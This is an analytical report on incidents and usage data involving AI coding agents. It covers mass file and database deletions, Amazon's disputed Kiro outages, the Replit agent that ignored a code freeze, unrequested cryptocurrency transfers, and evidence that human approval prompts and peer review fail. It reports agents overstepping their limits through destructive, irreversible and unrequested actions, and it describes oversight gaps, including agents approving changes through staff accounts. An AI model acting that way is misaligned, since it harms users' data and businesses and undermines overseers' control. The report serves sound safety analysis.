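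In September, an agent repairing software that analyses stock-options data deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, published by SC Media UK, summarised a TechRadar report of the case. The agent completed most of its jobs correctly, but one job, rebuilding a test environment, involved Windows junctions, which are pointers that look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as real folders and followed them into the live files. It also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the file history could not be recovered. Frequent commits, which OpenAI recommends to Codex users, do not protect against such a loss if the agent can reach the only copy of the repository. Developers on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote backup.

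The third case may not have involved an agent. Tom's Hardware reported it in October 2026 in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, but the story began with the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, as Gil (2026) explains in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources said that the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. Aftonbladet reported that hundreds of days of work were lost, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

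A few days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's own investigation had found that a person deleted the series by mistake and that no AI was involved. The raw footage survives, but the series needs a new edit. TV4's version is more credible, though not proven, because its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, made the denial on the record, while Aftonbladet's sources remain anonymous. The cost would be much the same under either version, because nobody could restore the finished edit from a backup.

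### Cyera's 188 cases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the security company Cyera, is the largest count of AI incidents cited in this report. It drew on 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. The sources included the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and online discussions of production failures. Halamish and Tokarev used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, identify harm done by agents and categorise it, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system had harmed an organisation directly, without an outside attacker.

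Cyera has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security products for AI agents. The article ends with a list of controls that companies should have in place before using agents. This interest is a reason to look closely at how the cases were counted, though it doesn't make them false.

The counts are imprecise. Halamish and Tokarev describe the 188 cases both as harm without an attacker and as incidents that directly involved companies' production environments, which are different criteria. Their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344, and they don't say whether an incident can appear in more than one category. Some examples are only loosely cases of damage by an agent, such as stranded robotaxis and a Sears customer-service system whose data anyone could reach through a badly configured database. Three entries each describe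 a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop, which may be a coincidence or the same story counted more than once.

The records can be checked against the known facts of the PocketOS case. Halamish and Tokarev wrote on 28 May that the company had permanently lost some recent data, a month after Crane had announced its recovery. Other collections have similar weaknesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a summary marked as AI-generated, reports the deletion of all backups and significant data loss. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page is more careful and qualifies the deletion with "reportedly", but its entry relies on three press reports of an event that the press knew about mainly from Crane. Several databases can therefore repeat a single post on X and appear to confirm it independently.

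The collection is still useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong. The largest group is 65 incidents of deleted data and destroyed code, most of which Halamish and Tokarev attribute to coding agents that ran without a confirmation step. Other cases involve harm that no backup would reverse. One user reported that Claude Code moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, between the user's trading accounts when asked only to close a single cryptocurrency position. The collection also includes an outage at Amazon whose cause Amazon disputes.

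### From a chain of events to a rate

A well-documented case can show that a sequence of events is possible and which steps in it mattered. If the PocketOS token had been valid only for web addresses, Railway would have refused the deletion. A delay before the deletion took effect would have let Crane cancel it, and a recent copy with another provider would have spared his customers the disruption that Saturday. This reasoning doesn't require statistics, and a company can check its own systems for the same weaknesses. The booking service, for example, could search its developers' laptops for stray tokens.

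In the Replit and PocketOS accidents, an agent working outside production could still change live data. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, one request deleted both the database and the backups its owner could see, and recovery depended on a copy held by the provider. GitLab's recovery in 2017 also depended on luck. These cases don't show that providers usually have a spare copy, because an owner who got everything back may be more willing to publish the story than one who lost the business.

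The formula for expected harm includes the chance that an irreversible action is wrong. These cases can't be used to estimate that chance, because they were reported only because something went wrong. If the agent had met the same credential mismatch and stopped to ask for help, Crane would have had nothing to post about. The cases also don't allow a comparison with human engineers, whose accidental deletions seldom make the news.

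Cyera's total has the same gap. If agents carried out a million tasks with access to production over the period of the study, 188 harmful cases would mean about one in 5,300 tasks. With a billion tasks, it would be one in 5.3 million. Nobody outside the vendors is likely to know which figure is closer. Halamish and Tokarev think they are seeing only a fraction of the problem, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet about leaked passwords and agents with too much access. If one case in a hundred became public, both rates would be a hundred times higher.

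Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of tools such as Claude Code and Cursor's agent mode. The rise alone does not show whether cases became more common per task. If public cases rose sixfold while agents did ten times as much work, the number of cases per task would have fallen by 40%.

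## The disputed outages at Amazon

At the small companies, the person using the agent described the accident publicly, but engineers at a large company who see a failure usually can't speak under their own names, and the official account comes from an employer with customers to reassure. In February 2026 the Financial Times (FT) reported that Amazon's AI tools had played a part in outages at AWS, its cloud business, and in March it linked AI to failures of Amazon's shopping site. The FT relied on unnamed employees and internal documents, and Amazon published a correction each time. GeekWire observed that such stories are particularly unwelcome to Amazon because it also sells agents like these to its cloud customers.

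### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Four people told the FT that in mid-December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to an AWS system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a normal way to repair a development copy, because a tool can rebuild it from the infrastructure files and no customers are using it. In production, the service stays down until the rebuild is finished.

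Amazon replied that the event was "extremely limited". It affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Customers' own servers, storage and databases kept running, and nobody contacted Amazon about the interruption. A spokesperson said that the event was brief and that the region was one of two in mainland China, according to the Reuters report in The Standard.

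These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon's statement gives no duration, so it doesn't contradict the 13-hour figure, and most customers can go half a day without a spending report. A senior AWS employee quoted by the FT also called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

The FT reported a second incident, which according to The Decoder involved another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes Amazon's earlier statement to the FT that "in both instances, this was user error, not AI error".

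### How an agent inherits a role

Amazon traced the December outage to a misconfigured role. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. When an engineer signs in and takes on a role, AWS issues temporary credentials. Programs running in the engineer's session, including an AI agent, can use those credentials. If the agent requests a deletion that the role permits, AWS carries it out, even if the engineer didn't want it.

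The agent therefore gets every permission the role has, including ones the engineer has forgotten or never knew about. Suppose a developer at the booking service has a role for restarting the live system, and someone once added the right to delete databases. The developer may use the role for years without deleting anything, because restarts don't require it. But an agent told to clear a fault may try any command that seems likely to work, including one that deletes a database.

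According to The Decoder's summary of the FT report, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval. Consistent with this, an AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and described the problem as one of user access control, "not an AI autonomy issue".

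The spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, unless the user configures it differently. If that is correct, either someone had loosened that setting or a person approved the step that caused the outage. Amazon did not specify which in its statement. The senior employee told the FT that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that the setting had been loosened. In that case, autonomy was part of the problem, since the excessive permissions were dangerous partly because nobody checked how the agent used them. If a person approved the deletion, the case resembles Grigorev's, in which a human read a plausible proposal and approved it.

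TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

### The shopping site in March

The second dispute concerned Amazon's shops, where an outage stops sales directly. On 5 March 2026, product listings and checkout began showing error pages. Complaints to Downdetector, which collects users' reports of outages, jumped at about 2 p.m. New York time, according to TTNews' *Amazon Web Outage Strands Customers*. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reported a total of more than 22,000 complaints and quoted Amazon's explanation at the time, "a software code deployment". Roytburg (2026), in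 *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, described a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices and their account details. It was one of four high-severity incidents on the site in a week, according to the FT.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's technology, used part of a weekly meeting on 10 March to discuss the failures. He told staff by email that the site's availability "has not been good recently". A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Treadwell also wrote that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop, according to CNBC, as cited by Roytburg.

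Amazon said in its correction that the meeting had covered a few unrelated outages from a single week. Only one involved AI tools, and Amazon said its cause was unrelated to AI. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that none of the outages involved AI-written code or AWS, and that the FT had corrected some of its first claims.

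Both accounts could be largely accurate, because they cover different periods and use different terms. The trend in the briefing note went back to the third quarter of 2025, according to Roytburg, while Amazon's count covers one week in March. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written". If an engineer asks an AI assistant which setting to change and then types the change by hand, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. Amazon's statement doesn't cover the months before March, and the parts of the note quoted in the press don't include the number of incidents involving AI.

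Someone removed the reference to generative AI from the document before the meeting. The FT saw both versions. The deletion is weak evidence about the cause of the outages, because managers may have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding, or an early draft may have blamed AI before anyone had finished investigating. A list of the incidents with a cause for each would settle the question, but The Stack found that Amazon publishes only about one full post-mortem a year. The Decoder reported that the Cost Explorer post-mortem stayed internal.

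### What the outages cost

In an earlier failure, on 2 March, Amazon's checkout displayed the wrong delivery times. This caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. That is the most specific figure for lost sales, but it is second-hand, and Amazon's public statement contains no figure for lost orders.

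Lost orders are also harder to count than errors, because a company has to estimate how many orders it would normally have received and subtract those that arrived. Some customers who couldn't order may have bought the same thing the next day. If the average order were worth $40, a figure assumed here only to show scale, 120,000 lost orders would represent $4.8 million in sales and much less in profit.

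The figure can't be applied to 5 March, when the failure was of a different kind and many shoppers couldn't check out at all. The 22,000 Downdetector reports don't help much either, because most people who see an error page don't report it there.

Some of the cost fell on independent merchants, who sell through Amazon's site and pay it for advertising. Ordoro (2026), which makes software for online sellers, passed on a report by the trade site eCommerceBytes that several merchants' advertising campaigns had kept running during the outage, so the merchants paid for clicks from customers who struggled to complete a purchase.

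### The remedies, and the argument about them

Amazon confirms one remedy for the December outage, "mandatory peer review for production access" at AWS. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. It is also unclear whether a colleague must approve each command or only the engineer's request to enter production. If only the request needs approval, an agent could still delete an environment once the engineer was in, provided the role allowed it.

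The newsletter Last Week in AWS objected that peer review depends on the people Amazon had been laying off. Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January, but Roytburg reports that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, so Amazon may have lost fewer reviewers than one would expect from these totals. Peer review also requires reviewers to read the code they approve. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, Nolan (2026) reported that an Amazon engineer told Fortune anonymously that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", though this is one person's impression of a very large company.

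The FT reported that junior and mid-level engineers working on Amazon's shopping site would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this as settled policy. But Amazon said in its March statement that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

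Citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, NDTV also described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. The Safety Mag reported that changes also had to pass automated reliability checks. If these rules applied to every change, whether or not AI had helped with it, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI while still requiring more approvals than before. A general rule would also be easier to enforce, because reviewers often can't tell whether an engineer used an AI assistant.

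Some later accounts omit these distinctions. *Governing AI Agents*, an article from the Wharton business school's AI lab, presents the senior reviews as fact and bases advice for managers on them. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes outages in both the shop and AWS to inadequate review of AI-generated code, although Amazon denies that AI-written code caused the shop's failures. The AI Incident Database handles the December case better because it lists Amazon's response beside the press reports.

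### "User error" and "AI error"

With the labels set aside, the two sides agree on a good deal.

| Point | Press accounts | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer failed in December 2025 | Yes, for 13 hours | Yes, "brief", in one region |
| Engineers were using an AI tool | Yes, Kiro | Yes, but a coincidence |
| The agent chose to delete the environment | Yes, according to unnamed employees | Neither confirmed nor denied |
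| The agent had too much access | It had the operator's permissions | The role was broader than expected |
| A second event took place | Yes, at AWS | Yes, but outside AWS |
| AI tools were involved in the shop's outages | Yes, as a factor in a trend since 2025 | In one recent incident, but not as its cause |
| AI-written code caused outages in March | Early reports suggested it | No |
| AI-assisted retail changes need senior approval | Yes | No |

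The main disagreement about the December outage is over which cause to blame. Amazon called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, and argued that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any tool or with a manual command. Amazon is right about the permission, since AWS would have refused the deletion under a narrower role, whoever requested it. But if the FT's sources are right, the outage also depended on the agent's choice, because the same role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had picked a smaller repair.

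In the formula for expected harm, Amazon's explanation concerns the average loss, which grows with the access a role gives. The employees' account concerns the chance of a wrong action and the absence of a check. A company can reduce any of these, so it has reason to review both the role's access and the agent's settings, whether it calls an outage "user error" or "AI error." Amazon's remedy is more balanced than its explanation, because peer review adds a check on mistakes by both people and agents.

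Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, argues that people who blame every outage on a language model miss the mechanism that made it possible. Hall's example is a much bigger AWS failure in October 2025, which disrupted services such as Reddit and Snapchat and involved no AI-written code. Its published cause was a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which operations happen to run, like the booking service's double booking. It occurred in the automated system that manages internet addresses and erased the address of a widely used database service.

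How the error happened also determines which safeguard could have worked. In Amazon's account of the wiki incident, an engineer made the change on bad advice from an AI tool, so restricting the tool's permissions would not have helped. The engineer needed a way to see that the advice came from an old page. Wharton recommends making agents cite up-to-date sources, and an assistant could display the page's date next to its answer. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. It also conceded that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". Preventing that requires a limit on how far the effects of any one change can spread, whatever prompted it.

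Bad code usually passes through a repository before it reaches customers, so tests and reviewers can catch it. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code review, told Nolan that an AI assistant had written code that looked valid but relied on wrong assumptions about the company's systems. Loker said the code might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the production database if released. A reviewer needs to know the system well to catch such a fault, and a test has to resemble production closely enough to trigger it.

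**A direct action by an agent** may bypass the repository. If Kiro deleted the Cost Explorer environment with a command, there may have been no changed code for a colleague to review. The available protections would have been a role with fewer permissions, an approval prompt before the deletion, or a delay that let someone cancel it. The senior sign-off that the FT reported for Amazon's shop would do little to prevent such a deletion if it applied only to code changes. It could catch bad code, but it would catch bad advice only if the engineer's resulting change also went to a reviewer.

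### Since March

Amazon has continued to give its agents more independence. In August, AWS launched a product for coding around the clock (SiliconANGLE, *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development*, 2026). *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), from a small local news site, reports that one of the company's senior security engineers argued in June that human review breaks down when people have to repeat it often, because "humans are not terribly consistent". If the report is accurate, one of Amazon's own senior security engineers doubts a safeguard of the kind the company announced after the Cost Explorer outage, at least for frequent, repetitive approvals.

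In October, Amazon's senior engineers sent the company's software developers a memo that addressed the pressure to use AI. Terkowitz (2026) published the text in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The senior engineers urge developers to adopt AI in their daily work as soon as possible, and predict that it will be central to software engineering. They also call measures such as the amount of AI use or the number of code changes "deeply flawed", mainly because they are disconnected from what matters, and warn that using them as targets could drive up costs and complexity. They would rather judge teams by long-term results, though they say the flawed measures have so far correlated well with results that matter. A target for code changes would give teams a reason to deploy more often and review less. Judging them by long-term results should weaken that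 incentive if managers apply this measure.

In November Amazon announced that thousands of autonomous agents had written every line of AWS Emulator, a program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes the project. An emulator is a fairly safe place to try this much autonomy, because if it imitates a cloud service wrongly, a developer may get a misleading test result, but the live service keeps running.

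## What usage records show about autonomy and risk

Incident reports leave out tasks that went well, but companies that sell agents have records of those too. Anthropic published a large analysis of such records in February 2026. The 0.8% share of irreversible actions in the formula for expected harm comes from that analysis.

### Two sets of records

The first set is traffic through Anthropic's public API, the programming interface that other companies use to build agents on its models. It covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same job, so it analysed each tool call separately. The second set comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from beginning to end. This set covers only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

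To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic's researchers had Claude classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves. They checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could.

### How long agents work alone

Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell slightly, while the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it.

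Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model takes less time to do the same work, as does an agent that hands parts of it to helper agents. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so short turns aren't necessarily safe.

Other records have the same mix of many short turns and a few very long ones. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions in the United States from one week in June. The median turn took 63 seconds, but the mean was more than six minutes. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. The median Claude Code turn in these sessions took about 20 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

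When the harness shortens a conversation, the agent may lose a warning from early in the conversation. In the Copilot records, Liu and colleagues found that shortening took place in 7.8% of sessions and removed over 70% of the prompt. Those sessions were long, and the shortening affected 44% of all the text the models processed.

Turn length also doesn't show how many agents a person runs at once, and a developer running three can watch only one of them closely. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents working simultaneously at some point each week. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that a model estimated would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold in about half a year.

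The work has moved closer to production. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share spent on operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it. At the booking service, the developer would decide that double bookings must stop, and the agent would usually decide whether to move the duplicate appointments or delete them. Grigorev's agent was also deciding how to do a task when it chose `terraform destroy`.

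### From approving to watching

New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the tool around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

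That interpretation is plausible, but there are others. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked working this way may have given up before their 750th session. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some beginners may not have found the setting to change that.

Watching also works better when mistakes can be undone. A developer can interrupt a bad edit and reverse it, but GitLab's engineer lost data despite stopping the wrong command almost immediately.

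Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on its public API for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Human involvement is therefore less common in tasks where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

An agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in their logs, where Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns and users interrupted it in 4.5%. The difference from Anthropic's result surprised them, and it could come from the different users, months or definitions. Their developers were paying attention, because they corrected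 or rejected the agent's work, or reported a failure, after about 46% of prompts.

These developers may not be typical. *AgentLogs* (2026), which describes another collection of session records, points out that SWE-chat includes only people who installed a logging tool and saved its records with their code. This requirement favours sessions that ended well.

### What a 97% approval rate means

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, gave the approval rate for prompts as 93%.

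Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests without reading them. The approval rate alone can't confirm this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Automated reviewers, which don't get tired, approve a similar share. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewing agent approved around 99% of the requests it received inside the company. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the equivalent check in Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The three systems send different kinds of action for review, so their rates can't be used to rank how strict they are.

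The plan figure suggests that users are willing to say no. But the gap between 3% and 39% is partly due to differences in what users are asked to approve. A developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, while a permission prompt usually concerns one small step in work they have already requested.

Many users have switched off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses them, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule.

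A rule that allows every command starting with `python` permits nearly everything that the approval prompts were meant to control, because a Python program can delete files or call a cloud service. Trębacz and colleagues found this rule among a "sizable minority" of Codex users at OpenAI. One person's settings allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no sandbox or approvals. The booking service's managers could think every command needed approval when one developer's settings file had removed most of the approval steps months earlier.

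Approval prompts can fail even when people read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Like the accidents at small companies, these reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

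### How risky the actions are

To estimate risk, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Claude read each call in context and scored its risk from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm. It scored autonomy on a similar scale. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. One of the riskier groups, deploying fixes to production web applications, averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy.

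Claude classified 73% of the calls as having a human in the loop in some way and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. It classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. A conversation can contain a person's words without that person steering the agent, as when an agent screens customers' messages. So at least a quarter of the calls probably had no human involvement that Anthropic could detect, though some customers may have people checking the results later in systems Anthropic can't observe.

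Claude also couldn't separate real actions from tests. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups were security evaluations, and it could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place. The records also omit the damage an action causes. For example, they contain the agent's request to delete a table, but not that a salon lost its Saturday appointments as a result.

A company's own records can overstate human involvement too. *Who Approved This?* (2026) studies a financial technology startup and was written by someone whose own account was involved. The startup required a person other than the change's author to approve each change, but its coding agents worked through the staff's accounts, so the code-hosting platform recorded an agent's approval exactly as it would a person's. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) reports that, of 263 merges into the main version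 after the rule took effect, 71 rested solely on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Nobody recorded whether the lead had made a decision in those cases, and it is now too late to find out.

### A small share of a very large number

About 8,000 actions in Anthropic's sample, or 0.8%, were irreversible. Liu and colleagues studied a sample of Copilot use that contained 775 million tool calls in a single week. If the same share of those were irreversible, that would be 6.2 million actions a week. The share for Copilot may be quite different, because about half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were unrelated to software engineering.

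Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, a large share of sessions can include one. The median Copilot session had 13 tool calls, and a tenth of sessions had more than 111. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a session with 13 calls would have about a 10% chance of including at least one irreversible call, and a session with 111 calls would have a 59% chance. In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as deployment, so many long sessions would have none and some would have several.

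The 0.8% figure is a poor substitute for a count of harmful actions. Most irreversible actions do no harm, like the appointment reminders that the booking service sends. Some reversible actions are expensive, because a service may be down for hours while someone restores it.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a count in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They collected 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, and used a model to find every episode in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. In another 8.4%, the damage was easy to reverse, and in 11 episodes, or 0.07%, it was hard to reverse. In those 11, agents had, for example, published a release without confirmation or rewritten a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

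Eleven cases in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. At that rate, the 13.5 million Copilot sessions would have produced around 7,200 cases in one week. This only indicates the scale, because 11 is a small number and the two sets of sessions came from different users and tools. The model's severity labels were also the least reliable part of the study, matching those of human experts only 64% of the time. Some of the 1,361 cases labeled easily reversed may therefore have been worse, and some of the 11 may have been milder.

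The method also misses damage that nobody mentions in the chat. If the agent deletes the wrong appointments and the developer finds out two days later, the session looks like a success. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers often work around a fault without telling the agent.

Nine of the 11 serious cases affected something beyond the code and its settings, such as the project's history or an outside service. When agents run from a command line caused damage, 7.8% of the episodes affected outside systems, compared with 1.6% for agents inside a code editor. Developers in the two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the command line may not be the reason for the difference.

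Over time, developers objected less often per message, but a growing share of their objections were about agents violating explicit instructions. The Replit agent that ignored Lemkin's code freeze was an extreme case of this common complaint.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared harm under manual approval with harm in auto mode, where a classifier rather than the user checks actions. The comparison covered Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

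At that level or above, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These percentages apply only to sessions that the safety system flagged as suspicious, so they are not the chance of serious harm in an ordinary session. They can also make one mode look safer when both are equally dangerous. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 63 with serious harm. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic found. Auto mode might attract more flags because its sessions run longer, or because a dangerous command that the classifier blocked still looks alarming in the record. Anthropic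 doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out.

Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so users also chose their mode. Developers who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves would have used manual approval for the sessions in which an error could do the most damage. This difference in the work could produce the gap even if the classifier caught no more errors than people did. The bias could also run the other way, if people who chose auto mode gave it larger and riskier jobs.

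Anthropic published the comparison to justify the new default, so it had a reason to welcome the result, but the finding may still be right. In a separate test, Anthropic presented the same dangerous commands to 1,053 paid testers and to the classifier, so neither the flagging nor the users' choice of mode could affect the outcome.

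## Experiments on human approval and agent behaviour

### The approval study

Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers through a research company for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

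Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The margin of error is about two percentage points. Anthropic also found that refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The share of dangerous commands that got through rose from 83% to 95%. Tiredness may explain the rise, but shorter sessions would solve only a small part of the problem, because 83% got through even when the testers were fresh. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the rise reflects differences between testers rather than how long they had been working.

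The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers in a borrowed environment had no data of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do harm. The booking service's developer would have more reason to read a prompt that mentioned the appointments table. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and real dangers are often harder to see. For example, the request that deleted PocketOS's database identified its target only by a string of letters and digits.

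Every tester faced a dangerous command, so the study measures how often people refuse one, which the 97% approval rate in real use can't. But Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. Some of the 143 who refused the dangerous command may have recognised the danger, while others may simply refuse a lot of requests.

Anthropic had an interest in human reviewers doing badly, as it did in its comparison of flagged sessions. It doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. But Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, found the main point easy to believe and wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real". An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

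That advice does not conflict with the study in which people missed most of the danger. The study tested only how people answer a long series of prompts, and reading one planned change to a production database is a different task.

### Why teams of agents checked less

Companies can also divide a job among several agents and hope they catch one another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running the same model. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the study, which used five models, all versions of Claude.

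In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis, so catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445. No program could meet both targets, and the researchers measured which one the agents gave up.

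The researchers ran each of two arrangements about 30 times per model. In the first, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the second, a project-manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder agent, and the coders could not message one another.

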